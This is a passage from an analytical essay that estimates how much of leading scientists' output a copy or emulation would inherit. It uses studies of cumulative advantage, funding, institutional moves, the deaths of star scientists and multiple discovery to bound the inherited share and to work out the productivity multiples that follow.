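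Both the persistence studies and the Q model suggest that short-lived luck explains only a small part of a long career's record. But fame, a good laboratory and a steady supply of students can last for decades too, so 89 per cent is a ceiling for *s*. Kwiek and Szymula attribute the immobility partly to advantages that accumulate. Their sample also left out everyone who quit early, some of whom were able people with bad luck at the start.

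### Hanson's objection

Hanson argues that expected quality varies much less than publication counts. He also doubts that young copies of prolific researchers would have published as much if assigned to other fields.

That problem arises mainly when copies have to change fields. A copy of a mature biologist who works on the original's own problems keeps decades of relevant knowledge and avoids most of it. But a hundred people can't be experts in everything, so a society that staffed all its research with their copies would have to retrain many of them. The retrained copies would keep whatever general ability the originals had, but lose the match between person and subject that made the originals stars.

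Daniel and Todd tried to find out how much less people's expected output varies than their past records. Past citations predict future citations and prizes, and Olympiad scores predict success in mathematics, so they concluded that expected output in science is heavy-tailed. But the review left them a little less confident that very heavy tails are common. The overall guess given by 80,000 Hours is that expected output is still heavy-tailed in some important domains, though typically less so than past records suggest.

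Critics in the discussion under the review mostly objected to citations as a measure. One argued that science is close to a winner-takes-most market, because everybody cites the same paper even if the next best is nearly as good. Another pointed out that Usain Bolt earns far more than sprinters who finish a fraction of a second behind him. A third argued that citations can't count as a personal characteristic, because a paper attracts new citations by already having many.

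Daniel and Todd accept much of this, but reply that the random-impact rule counts against the strongest version of it. If an early hit made a scientist famous and fame brought citations, papers written after the hit should do better than those written before it, but they don't. They also concede that Q is only the kind of factor Sinatra and colleagues chose to fit, and that a different model might do as well. Their reply seems right about sudden fame, but it applies less to advantages a scientist has from the start, such as a famous supervisor, which would raise the citations of early and late papers alike.

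### Correcting the multiple

Even without knowing *s*, we can work out what each possible value would imply. Suppose the logarithm of a scientist's output has variance σ² and is the sum of two independent, normally distributed parts. The inherited part, which a copy would carry, has variance *s*σ². The remainder, made up of luck and circumstances, has variance (1 − *s*)σ².

An outstanding record usually reflects both high skill and good luck, and a copy inherits only the skill. On a log scale measured from the median, the best guess for the inherited part is *s* times the record. A record 100 times the median therefore implies an inherited lead of about 100ˢ, which is 10 times the median for *s* = 0.5 and about 3 times for *s* = 0.25.

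To get the multiple for the whole top hundred, we can reuse the argument behind the face-value formula Φ(σ − *z*)/*p*, where *p* is the fraction of researchers selected and *z* is the cutoff in standard deviations. This time, each researcher counts in proportion to inherited productivity alone:

- Weighting researchers in this way shifts the bell curve of the inherited part up by its own variance, *s*σ².
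- The record contains the inherited part, so the curve of log records moves up by *s*σ² as well, which is *s*σ standard deviations.
- The cutoff is now only *z* − *s*σ standard deviations above the middle, and a fraction Φ(*s*σ − *z*) lies beyond it.

Dividing by *p* gives the corrected top-hundred multiple over the average researcher:

Φ(*s*σ − *z*) / *p*

With 10 million researchers, *p* is 0.00001 and *z* is 4.265, as before. For σ = 1, the multiple falls from 55 to about 18 if *s* = 0.7, to 8 if *s* = 0.5, and to 3 if *s* = 0.25. If we compare with the median researcher instead of the average one, the multiple for *s* = 0.5 is 11.

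The fall is steep because luck matters most in extreme records. With *s* = 0.5, luck and ability contribute equally to the differences among all researchers, yet copying the top hundred gains only about a seventh of what their records suggest. Hanson's point about other fields implies an even smaller gain for copies that move to a new field. If only half of the inherited variance came from general abilities, those copies would in effect have *s* = 0.25 and a multiple of 3 instead of 8.

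The formula could still overstate how much a strong record reflects ability. It assumes that luck has the same kind of tail as ability, but 80,000 Hours notes that if luck has the heavier tail, the most extreme results will mainly reflect luck, even when ability matters a good deal for everyone else. The formula could also understate the role of ability if able people attract better circumstances, since ability and luck would then rise together and a strong record would be better evidence of ability.

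### Picking by trial instead of by record

Emulations would allow another way of choosing whom to copy. An employer could give many copies of the same person the same start and resources, set them to work on different problems, and average the results. This would remove differences in circumstances and most of the luck of individual projects, leaving the part of performance that copies inherit.

The employer would then be choosing the top hundred by inherited ability itself, whose standard deviation is √*s* times σ. The face-value formula applies again with √*s*·σ in place of σ:

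Φ(√*s*·σ − *z*) / *p*

For σ = 1 and *s* = 0.5, the multiple is about 19, more than twice as high as with selection by record. The table gives the multiple over the average researcher for both methods.

| Inherited share *s* | σ = 0.75, by record | σ = 0.75, by trial | σ = 1, by record | σ = 1, by trial | σ = 1.5, by record | σ = 1.5, by trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 22 | 55 | 55 | 285 | 285 |
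| 0.7 | 9 | 14 | 18 | 30 | 65 | 130 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 19 | 22 | 68 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 22 |

Testing everyone would mean scanning 10 million brains, but the employer could get most of the benefit by shortlisting the 10,000 researchers with the best records and running trials only on them. The multiple would then be about 17 instead of 19. The trials would need a better measure than citations, or fame would influence the results again. One commenter on Daniel and Todd's review suggested asking scientists known for their research taste, meaning their skill at choosing questions and interpreting results, who else has it.

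Another commenter guessed that for every academic at the top of a field, at least ten similarly talented people had bad luck with their early papers and never got that far. If that is even roughly true, many of the best brains to copy belong to people whose records would not put them in the top hundred.

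## How much comes from fame, money and assistants?

The ceiling of about 0.89 on *s*, the inherited share, still includes the effects of lasting fame, funding and assistants, which a brain scan would not capture. Several researchers have tried to measure how much these advantages add, mostly by comparing scientists who were similar until one won an honour, a grant or a better job.

### How small differences grow

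In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described a "Matthew effect" in science: well-known scientists get more credit than unknown ones for work of the same quality. The name comes from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have much receive more. The extra credit feeds a longer process, cumulative advantage, which works like this:

1. A scientist gets some early recognition, through ability, luck or both.
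2. The recognition brings grants, good students and a post at a well-equipped university.
3. With this help, the scientist does more and better work.
4. The new work brings more recognition, and the cycle repeats.

*And the award goes to…the Matthew Effect* compares the process to compound interest. Suppose a scientist's output in each round is ability times resources, and funders allocate resources in proportion to output in the previous round. Two scientists start with equal resources, but one is 10 per cent more able. The abler scientist produces 10 per cent more in the first round, 21 per cent more in the second, and 2.6 times as much in the tenth (1.1¹⁰). Two equally able scientists would have stayed level, so in that sense the whole gap comes from ability. But if resources were made equal again, the lead would shrink to 10 per cent. A copy of the better scientist, working under the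 same conditions as everyone else, would therefore keep only a tenth of the lead on a log scale.

Luck persists in the same way. If the two are equally able but one happens to start with 10 per cent more resources, that scientist stays 10 per cent ahead in every later round. Early success doesn't have to lead to more success, though. *Early-career setback and future career impact* lists ways the opposite could happen, such as winners becoming complacent and losers redoubling their efforts.

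Small differences in talent can also produce large differences in reward all at once. *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), by the economist Sherwin Rosen, explains that this happens when customers prefer one excellent performance to several mediocre ones and one performer can serve a huge audience at little extra cost. Science meets both conditions, since readers want the best paper on a question and any number of them can read it. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, cite Rosen's work for the possibility that recognition rises faster than ability. If a scientist collects most of the citations on a topic by being 5 per cent better than any rival, replacing all the rivals with copies of that scientist would improve the work by only 5 per cent.

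### What a prize does for old papers

Merton's example of an arbitrary honour was the French Academy, which has only forty seats and so has always excluded people as talented as its members. He called the position of those excluded the forty-first chair. In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) looked for people in that position in modern biology. They studied 424 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research foundation, appointed as investigators between 1984 and 2003. The appointment brings prestige and a large budget. They compared these investigators with 2,375 scientists who had won respected early-career prizes in the same fields.

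Papers the appointees wrote after their appointment received about 12 per cent more citations than papers by similar prizewinners. Comparing only papers in the same journals removed more than a third of this advantage. Even the rest could have come from better equipment and students rather than fame.

To isolate the effect of fame, Azoulay and colleagues studied papers that the appointees had published before the appointment, since it could not change the quality of those papers. They paired 3,636 of them with papers by the other prizewinners from the same journal and year, with nearly identical citation histories until then. Overall, the appointment made little difference. Only papers published in the year just before it clearly gained, receiving 24 more citations over the next ten years than the matched papers, which averaged 68. The boost was about twice as large for papers in less prestigious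 journals, where readers have less to judge a paper by, and it was smaller for scientists who were already eminent.

An increase from 68 citations to 92 is a factor of 1.35. About 13 such increases, multiplied together, would produce the top hundred's 55-fold recorded lead over the average researcher at σ = 1. But the comparison group had prizes too, so the study measures the effect of one more honour on people who already had some, and a lifetime of fame could have a considerably larger effect.

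### Winning and losing a first grant

Bol and colleagues isolated the effect of money more cleanly. The main Dutch research funder ranks recent PhDs who apply for an early-career grant of up to about €250,000 and funds everyone above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are nearly equal in merit, so later differences between the two groups should mostly come from the grant.

Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much in further grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000, not counting the original grant. Later, 26 per cent of the winners won a mid-career grant, compared with 10 per cent of the losers, and 28 per cent of the winners became full professors, compared with 19 per cent of the losers. The gap in mid-career grants arose partly because fewer losers applied (40 per cent, compared with 59 per cent of the winners).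 But even among those who applied, about 44 per cent of the winners succeeded, compared with only 25 per cent of the losers.

Cumulative advantage clearly affected funding and careers, but the grant did not lead to a detectable rise in publications, citations or h-index. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found a similar pattern in Britain. Winners of early-career medical grants went on to raise more research income but did not otherwise do better overall, although women who won gained citations and influence compared with women who did not.

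A first grant is small next to the budget of a leading laboratory, so these results don't show how a star would do with no budget. Money is certainly unequal enough to matter. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* reports that 1 per cent of the investigators funded by the National Institutes of Health get 11 per cent of the research project money, or 11 times the average. A lognormal distribution with that top share has a σ of about 1.1, as wide as many estimates for output. If output rose in proportion to money, funding alone could account for the whole spread in output.

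Scientific impact seems to rise more slowly than funding. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, compared grants with papers and citations over four years for Canadian university researchers in three disciplines. Researchers with more money had only slightly more impact, and impact per dollar was lower for holders of large grants. Even this weak relationship probably exists partly because funders try to pick productive people.

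### Who writes a professor's papers?

The evidence that assistants raise productivity is stronger. In *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022) combined publication records for 78,802 American professors with a federal survey of graduate students and postdocs. Professors in the most prestigious departments published roughly twice as many papers as those in the least prestigious. Zhang and colleagues divided each professor's papers into those written with members of their own research group and those written without.

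Professors averaged 1.92 papers a year in the 12 disciplines where they normally publish with their group, and 1.05 in the other 13. They published about as many papers without group members in both sets of disciplines (0.74 and 0.78 a year), so nearly all of the difference came from papers written with group members. In the 12 group-based disciplines, junior group members helped to write about 60 per cent of the average professor's papers.

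Prestigious departments have far more of these junior researchers. In the same disciplines, the top tenth of departments had 4.2 times as many funded researchers per professor as the bottom tenth, and 8.2 times as many in biology. The juniors at the top were hardly more productive than those at the bottom. Groups of the same size produced nearly the same number of papers in the more prestigious half of departments as in the less prestigious half.

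Zhang and colleagues also looked at 778 professors who changed universities mid-career. Those who moved to departments with more funded labour ended up with 0.9 more group members than similar professors who moved to departments with less. This supports the idea that a department's funding affects the size of a professor's group, though the estimate is imprecise.

They conclude that the labour advantage, rather than greater skill, largely explains the high output of elite professors. But their figures are consistent with other causes too. For each one-tenth rise in prestige, professors published 0.06 more papers a year with their group and 0.04 more without it, so about 40 per cent of the increase came from papers without group members. The study also counted papers without regard to quality, and professors with good ideas may have larger groups because those ideas attract students and money.

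If copies of the best scientists replaced everybody, they would replace assistants as well as co-authors, so output should be compared per person. Suppose a star with nine assistants publishes 20 papers a year, and a typical professor with one assistant publishes 3. The star publishes almost seven times as many papers, but the star's laboratory produces 2 per person and the professor's produces 1.5, a difference of only a third. A workforce of copies might have a larger advantage, because the assistants would be as able as the star. It would still produce well under seven times as much per person as the professor's laboratory, unless the star were also extraordinarily good at the assistants' work.

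### What happens when scientists move

If a good department makes its scientists productive, moving people between departments should change their output. Way, Morgan and colleagues tested this in *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment* (2019), which followed 2,453 computer scientists in the United States and Canada from their doctorates to their first faculty jobs. They matched 194 pairs of scientists who had similar training and early publications but took jobs at departments of different prestige. The scientist at the more prestigious department published 5.1 more papers on average over the next five years. Among pairs who took equally prestigious jobs, the one with the more prestigious doctorate did not publish more.

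Way and colleagues can't rule out that hiring committees spotted promise that early publications did not reveal. If the committees did, some of the 5.1 papers are due to the person rather than the department.

Studies of later moves disagree. Chandra and Xu (2025), in *Where Discovery Happens*, followed life scientists who changed institutions and measured their output by citation-weighted papers in 15 journals, including *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science*. Institutions accounted for 50 to 60 per cent of the gap in average output between the places scientists left and the places they joined. A scientist who moved to a place with 20 per cent higher average output would therefore produce about 10 to 12 per cent more, on average. A revised version with nearly 40,000 movers, *Person and Place Effects in Scientific Discovery*, gives the same range and implies that scientists who leave a strong institution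 don't keep the benefit.

The percentage refers to gaps between institutions' averages, and colleagues at the same institution can differ enormously, so it doesn't mean that half of a star's lead comes from the employer. Among the 50 institutions with the most productive scientists, average output varied fourfold. If the institution accounts for half of that gap on a log scale, working at the top of the list rather than the bottom doubles a scientist's output, which is a big effect but small compared with a 55-fold lead.

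In *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies*, Yan and Ni (2026) tracked 11,535 American professors who changed universities between 2011 and 2020 and found that moving had almost no effect on their research output. Once they allowed for the trend in each person's output before the move, publications stayed within about 5 per cent of the expected level, even for moves to more prestigious universities. They also found no lasting gain in citations or top-cited papers. This suggests that prestigious universities mostly recruit people who are already productive.

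Their method could miss some benefits of moving. A young professor whose output is rising quickly would probably have slowed down without a move, so projecting the early trend forward probably overstates what they would have produced by staying. Yan and Ni also compared movers with similar colleagues who stayed and again found changes close to zero. But that comparison pooled moves in every direction, so gains from moving up could have cancelled losses from moving down.

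Chandra and Xu also looked at only a few leading journals in the life sciences, while Yan and Ni counted papers across all fields. Where scientists work may matter more for the most prominent papers. *Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026) reports that foreign-trained professors in the United States publish 1.13 more papers a year than their colleagues, and 0.89 more than colleagues in the same institution, field and rank. In the second comparison, their lead in papers among the most cited 1 per cent almost disappears. The number of papers seems to depend mainly on the person, while the number of highly cited ones is associated with the institution. But good institutions may simply hire the people who write highly cited papers. Yan and Ni found no gain after moves, which favours that explanation.

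### What a copy would keep

A copy inherits any advantage that has changed how the scientist thinks. If someone learned how to choose problems during ten years in a superb laboratory, every copy of that person has that skill too, even if getting into the laboratory was pure luck. This is a reason to set *s* higher for copies of mature scientists than for copies of young people with the same natural talent.

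Fame is different, because it depends on how a scientist compares with others. Readers' time and the number of prizes are limited, so 10,000 copies of a famous scientist would have to share the attention that the original received. If fame gets a paper 35 per cent more citations, that helps its author in the rankings, but it wouldn't increase total citations if every author were equally famous.

Funding and equipment fall in between. A society that can run a million emulations could give all of them good software, quick access to experiments and no teaching duties. Copies of stars would then work under conditions as good as their originals had. Copies of typical researchers would too, and they would gain more because most of them have never had such conditions. Suppose a star produces ten times as much as an average researcher, with a factor of two coming from better conditions and a factor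 of five from the person. Giving everyone the star's conditions would double the average researcher's output and reduce the star's lead from tenfold to fivefold. Copying only the star would still give the society ten times today's average output per researcher, but it could get a doubling from better conditions alone, whomever it copied.

Colleagues are an exception, because copies of star scientists would have each other as colleagues. In the 2025 version of their paper, Chandra and Xu attribute about two-thirds of the institutional effect to the presence of star researchers, meaning the top 5 per cent by output within each institution. If that is right, copies of the best scientists would bring most of a great institution's advantage. But the estimate is shaky, because an earlier draft, *Productivity Differences in Fundamental Life-Sciences Discovery* (2024), attributed only 20 to 25 per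 cent of the institutional effect to stars, and 40 to 50 per cent of the productivity gaps to institutions.

### A plausible range for *s*

A reasonable range for *s* is 0.3 to 0.7, with 0.5 as a middle value. This range is a judgement based on conflicting studies. If *s* is 0.7, lasting circumstances make up about a fifth of the 0.89 that persists over a career, which would fit the findings on Yan and Ni's movers and on the Dutch applicants whose grants did not raise their output. If *s* is 0.3, circumstances make up two-thirds of it. Assistants and institutions would then have to matter about as much as Zhang and colleagues believe, both within universities and between them.

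None of these researchers measured *s* directly. Professors who change universities take their reputations, co-authors and unfinished projects with them, so whatever stays constant after a move includes much more than a brain scan would capture. The grant studies cover young scientists near a funding cutoff, and the Hughes study looks at one extra honour for people who were already successful. Nobody has tested how a scientist from the top hundred would do if they started again with an ordinary reputation, budget and staff.

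If σ = 1 and originals are chosen by their records, lowering *s* from 0.7 to 0.3 cuts the top hundred's advantage over the average researcher from about 18 times to about 4 times.

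## What is lost when a leading scientist dies or leaves?

Another way to judge how much a leading scientist contributes is to see how other scientists' output changes when that scientist suddenly dies or leaves. Economists have studied early deaths, political dismissals and mass emigration because none of these is caused by how well the remaining scientists are working. Later changes in the remaining scientists' output should therefore mostly come from the loss.

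### 112 sudden deaths

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) started with 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5 per cent of the profession. Each had at least one mark of eminence, such as exceptional funding or citations, membership of the National Academy of Sciences or an early-career prize. Between 1979 and 2003, 248 of them died at 67 or younger while still active in research, and 112 of those deaths were sudden. The scientists who died suddenly had published about 140 papers each and died at an average age of 57.

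The stars had 5,267 coauthors on the faculties of American medical schools, an average of 47 each. This count includes students and postdocs only if they had since joined a faculty. The median coauthor had written one paper with the star, and on average their last joint paper was nine years old.

Azoulay and colleagues matched each of 5,064 coauthors with a control, a scientist of similar career age, output and collaboration history whose own star coauthor was still alive. They then compared how the two groups' output changed after the death. If the controls' output rose by 10 per cent and the bereaved coauthors' by only 2 per cent, for example, the death would have left the coauthors' output about 7 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been (1.02 ÷ 1.10 = 0.93).

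Azoulay and colleagues weighted each paper by its journal's impact factor, the average number of citations that the journal's recent papers receive. By this measure, the coauthors' output fell by 8.2 per cent relative to the controls, or by 5.3 per cent when papers written with the star were excluded. The gap became statistically clear only three or four years after the death and never closed, so grief is an unlikely explanation. The researchers found no effect when they gave the controls random, fictitious dates of bereavement.

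### Ideas or connections?

The breakup of research teams probably doesn't fully explain why coauthors publish less after a star dies. If it did, people with joint projects under way should have suffered most, but output fell only about two percentage points more for coauthors who had published with the star in the previous three years than for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Scientists who had written just one or two papers with the star still published about 5.5 per cent less of their own work.

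Azoulay and colleagues also tested whether stars help coauthors through connections, by sitting on grant panels, introducing people to each other or looking after former students. Coauthors' losses were no larger when the star had recently served on an NIH grant panel or had collaborators who did. Losses were slightly larger when the star linked many otherwise unconnected scientists, but the difference was not statistically significant. Former trainees, if anything, lost less than other coauthors.

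Closeness in subject made a larger difference. Azoulay and colleagues measured it by the overlap in the keywords that the National Library of Medicine attaches to papers, leaving out joint papers. The quarter of coauthors closest to the star in subject lost about 17 per cent of their output, and the others lost 6.5 per cent. Coauthors' output fell by about 11 per cent after the death of a very highly cited star, compared with 3 per cent for other stars. The size of the star's grants made little difference. Coauthors who had only appeared with the star in the middle of an author list, and may hardly have known the star, lost no output. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had mainly lost a source of ideas.

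Azoulay and colleagues rightly call their case for lost ideas circumstantial. The difference by subject is barely statistically significant, and the difference by citations falls short of the usual threshold. A star who works on the same problems as a coauthor is also the most likely to recommend the coauthor's papers to an editor, and they could not test for this influence. Lost ideas explain the results better than lost grant money does, but the loss of the star's advocacy might explain them too.

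If a star has 47 coauthors and each one's output falls by 5.3 per cent, the combined loss equals the whole output of about 2.5 coauthors. The stars had published 140 papers each, compared with 88 for the average coauthor, so a star's own output equalled that of about 1.6 coauthors. When a star dies, science may therefore lose more from the fall in coauthors' output than from the loss of the star's own. The comparison is rough, because a paper by two of the coauthors counts twice and the stars had longer careers.

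It also covers stars in the top 5 per cent of their profession, a much larger group than the world's best hundred. More than a quarter of the coauthors and controls were on the same elite list. Coauthors suffered larger losses when the star who died was very highly cited, which suggests that losing one of the best hundred would hurt them more, but the sample is too small to estimate how much more.

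### Newcomers after a death

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied everyone who worked on the star's subject, whether or not they had collaborated with the star. The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's claim that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Their sample of 452 deaths was larger because it included stars who died after a long illness.

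For each paper a star published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, an algorithm searched the PubMed database for other papers on the same topic, using titles, abstracts and keywords but not citations. This produced 3,076 small subfields, with an average of 76 papers each at the time of the star's death. Azoulay and colleagues compared them with 31,142 subfields built in the same way around similar papers by stars who were still alive.

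After a star scientist died, the star's former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, not counting papers by the star. Other scientists published 8.6 per cent more there. Within five years, this increase made up for the collaborators' decline.

Many of the additional papers were important. This table shows the change in the number of papers by non-collaborators according to how often other scientists eventually cited them, compared with all biomedical papers from the same year:

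| Citation rank of the paper | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1 per cent | +38% |

The first three changes are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer research and on research from outside the subfield.

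The stars apparently had not kept outsiders out directly, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on an NIH grant panel and only three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Papers by non-collaborators increased by about 13 per cent after the more highly cited half of the stars died, but by only 4 per cent after the other half died. The growth also tended to be smaller where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels or held much of the subfield's funding, although most of these differences could be due to chance.

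The newcomers' total output did not rise, because their papers in the star's subfield replaced papers they would have written elsewhere. The earlier study found that coauthors' total output falls, so the two results together imply that science as a whole produces slightly fewer papers after a star's death. Science may still gain if the newcomers' work is better than what they would otherwise have done, but Azoulay and colleagues measured the newcomers' total output in papers and grants, not citations. They consider the overall effect on society ambiguous. A dominant figure may hold back newcomers in a mature field, but help a young field agree on methods.

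If outsiders write some of the most cited papers in a subfield once its star is gone, part of the star's lead came from occupying an area where others could also have done productive work. Copies of the star could not all have that advantage, just as they could not all have the star's fame. And if copies of today's stars kept working indefinitely, newcomers might never get the openings that deaths now create, in addition to the loss of variety among the copies themselves.

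### Which coauthors lose most?

In *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, Si and Wang (2026) also studied coauthors, using a finer measure of how close two scientists are intellectually. Two journals are close if they cite the same other journals in similar proportions, and two scientists are close if they publish in closely related journals. Si and Wang left out joint papers so that collaborating would not by itself make two scientists look similar. They applied the measure to 9,263 pairs, each made up of a coauthor and one of 63 prolific life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1995 and 2008.

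They divided the pairs into the closest 40 per cent, a middle group of 45 per cent and the most distant 15 per cent. Relative to the middle group, the closest coauthors published 11 per cent fewer papers and 11 per cent fewer highly cited papers after the death, and their output weighted by journal impact fell by 18 per cent. The most distant coauthors published 13.5 per cent fewer papers, with no clear change in the quality measures. The middle group's output hardly changed.

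Si and Wang's explanation is that people in the star's specialty pick up ideas and unwritten know-how that help them do important work, while people in distant specialties depend on the star for skills they lack, as a clinician might depend on a statistician. Without the star's skills, the second group completes fewer papers.

The finding for close coauthors fits the earlier evidence on subject overlap, but the finding for distant ones is weaker. Si and Wang drew the boundaries between the groups after looking at plots of the results, although they report that other boundaries give the same pattern. A formal test could not rule out a loss of papers that changes steadily with distance rather than being largest at both ends (*p* = 0.16). When they analysed the distant coauthors separately, using a method suited to counts of papers, their output ten years after the death was no lower than expected,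 so their loss appears only in comparison with the middle group.

In *Reconceptualizing Stars* (2012), Alexander Oettl measured immunologists' helpfulness by how often other scientists thanked them in acknowledgements, and followed the coauthors of 149 scientists who died. When a very helpful scientist died, the quality of the coauthors' output fell, but its quantity did not. The deaths of highly productive scientists of only average helpfulness had no detectable effect on coauthors. Losing a scientist who had given criticism and advice hurt coauthors more than losing one who had supplied materials or technical help.

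Choosing the hundred originals by their publications could therefore miss people whose main contribution is improving other people's work. An employer could look for these people by running trials that compare how well whole groups perform with and without a particular person's copies.

### Dismissals in Germany

The Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German universities in 1933. Some departments lost several of their best scientists at once, while others lost nobody. In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger (2012) used this difference to study the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts, with data from 1925 to 1938. He found no evidence that those who stayed produced less after losing colleagues, even outstanding ones.

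Another version of the work, also titled *Peer Effects in Science*, reports that this independence did not extend to doctoral students, for whom the quality of local faculty was very important. It also reports that professors' output depended strongly on the quality of their coauthors, wherever those coauthors worked.

Similarly, in the American study of 112 deaths, coauthors at the star's own institution lost no more than coauthors elsewhere. Both results are hard to reconcile with Chandra and Xu's estimate that star colleagues account for about two-thirds of an institution's effect on productivity. The disagreement may arise because modern biologists often share equipment and staff with the laboratory next door, while mathematicians in the 1930s needed little from colleagues in nearby offices. Still, the German evidence is a reason for caution about how much copies of stars would gain just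 from working near one another.

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016), a later study, compared the dismissals with the bombing of university buildings in the Second World War. Losing 10 per cent of a department's human capital reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted. Losing 10 per cent of its physical capital reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and that effect faded. The lasting decline is compatible with the earlier finding about colleagues, because a department can lose the work of the people who were dismissed even if everyone who remains is as productive as before.

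### Soviet mathematicians

After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its mathematicians emigrated to the United States. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, found that American mathematicians whose research overlapped with that of the Soviets became less productive. They were more likely to move to lower-quality institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write a "home run" paper. The newcomers' papers made up for the decline, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that they greatly increased total output.

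This episode comes closest to replacing ordinary researchers with better ones, because many of the émigrés were very strong mathematicians and competed with Americans for the same posts. The total number of papers hardly changed. But that number also depends on how many posts universities pay for and how many articles journals accept, so it could stay the same while the mathematics improved. It's also hard to know what the displaced Americans would have achieved if they had kept their jobs. A society staffing its research with emulations could create as many positions as its computers allowed, so the newcomers would not have to displace anyone.

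In *Which Peers Matter?*, Borjas and Doran studied the mathematicians who had stayed behind. They found that people working on the same ideas competed strongly, so a rival's departure could be an advantage. Knowledge passed between mathematicians mainly when good researchers worked together directly. A VoxEU column therefore suggests that policy and research on peers should focus on collaboration.

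The biomedical evidence is broadly consistent with this. Scientists who had written papers with a star were worse off after the star died, while those who worked on the same subject without collaborating with the star found new opportunities. A star's contribution to other scientists' output therefore seems to depend on direct contact, and one person can collaborate closely with only a limited number of people. Copying would remove that limit, since every research group could have its own copy of the star.

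### Losing one star while the rest remain

All the studies of coauthors and colleagues measure how other people's output changes when one star, or at most a few, disappears and the rest of science carries on. They leave out the papers the star would have written. This is the larger omission when estimating the value of a copy, because a copy's main job would be to produce that work.

They also can't measure what the star gave the field while alive. A coauthor can keep using a method the star taught them ten years earlier, and anyone can read the star's published papers. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that a full account would need to include such benefits, but say they can't think of any experiment that would reveal them.

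Science may still need its stars as a group even if the death of one does little harm. If two stars would give a coauthor much the same advice, losing one does little harm because the other is still there, but losing both could do a great deal. The scientists in the elite sample had written papers with about 65 per cent of the relevant profession, which means that many people who lost one star still had access to others.

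For the same reason, the effect of a star's death is not a good guide to the effect of adding copies. A coauthor who already gets excellent advice from one copy may gain little from a second. The first copy might be worth as much as the original, but because of diminishing returns, the ten-thousandth adds much less.

### Would somebody else have made the discovery?

Science loses less from a star's unwritten papers if other people would soon have done the same work. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace each thought of natural selection. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They argued that once the necessary knowledge exists, somebody is likely to make the discovery.

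Robert Merton, who described the Matthew effect, examined 264 discoveries that more than one person had made independently in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four, and 17 had five or more. Merton suspected that many discoveries with only one recorded discoverer would have had more, because scientists often abandon a project when they learn that a rival has finished first.

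Derek de Solla Price compared these figures with a simple model. A thousand blindfolded people each reach into a tree for one of a thousand apples, and each apple is equally likely to attract any hand. The expected number of apples that exactly *k* people reach for is

1,000 × e⁻¹ / *k*!

where e is about 2.718 and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. The formula gives 184 apples with two people reaching for them, 61 with three and 15 with four, close to Merton's 179, 51 and 17.

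We can also use the model to work out how replaceable a discoverer is. If someone reaches for a particular apple, the chance that none of the other 999 people chose it is (999/1,000)⁹⁹⁹, or about 37 per cent. So if one person disappeared, somebody else would still make about 63 per cent of that person's discoveries, and the remaining 37 per cent would stay on the tree for the time being.

These percentages are only illustrative. Merton's cases are not a random sample of discoveries, and the model assumes that anyone could make any discovery. If only a few people could make some discoveries, a star's most important work could be much harder to replace than the average suggests. Historians also disagree about when two discoveries are the same. Thomas Kuhn counted twelve people who had grasped essential parts of the conservation of energy between 1830 and 1850, but he argued that they had not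 all discovered the same thing.

Merton thought multiple discoveries were compatible with scientific genius. He pointed to the physicist Lord Kelvin, who took part in at least 32 of them. It took 30 other scientists together to make the discoveries that Kelvin made by himself. In Merton's view, a genius does the work of many lesser scientists, even if others would have made each discovery anyway.

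That doesn't make Kelvin 30 times as productive as the others, because they all made other discoveries that the comparison leaves out. Some, including Hermann von Helmholtz and Lord Rayleigh, were among the greatest physicists of the century. But Merton's argument explains how a scientist can be replaceable and still well worth copying. If someone else would have made a discovery five years later, the first discoverer gave the world that discovery five years early. A single gain may be small, but if everybody in a workforce reached results sooner, they could also build on them sooner.

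### Many ordinary scientists or a few great ones?

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote in *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930) that experimental science owes much of its progress to mediocre people doing narrow, almost mechanical work. He meant this mainly as a complaint about specialisation. The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole turned it into a testable claim, which they called the Ortega hypothesis. It holds that great scientists depend on many small contributions from ordinary ones.

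In *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), the Coles looked at whose work physicists cited. Physicists mostly cited a small and eminent group, even when they were not eminent themselves. If the hypothesis were true, important papers would cite a great deal of research by little-known scientists. The Coles concluded that only a few scientists contribute to progress through their publications, and suggested that science might advance just as fast with fewer people in it.

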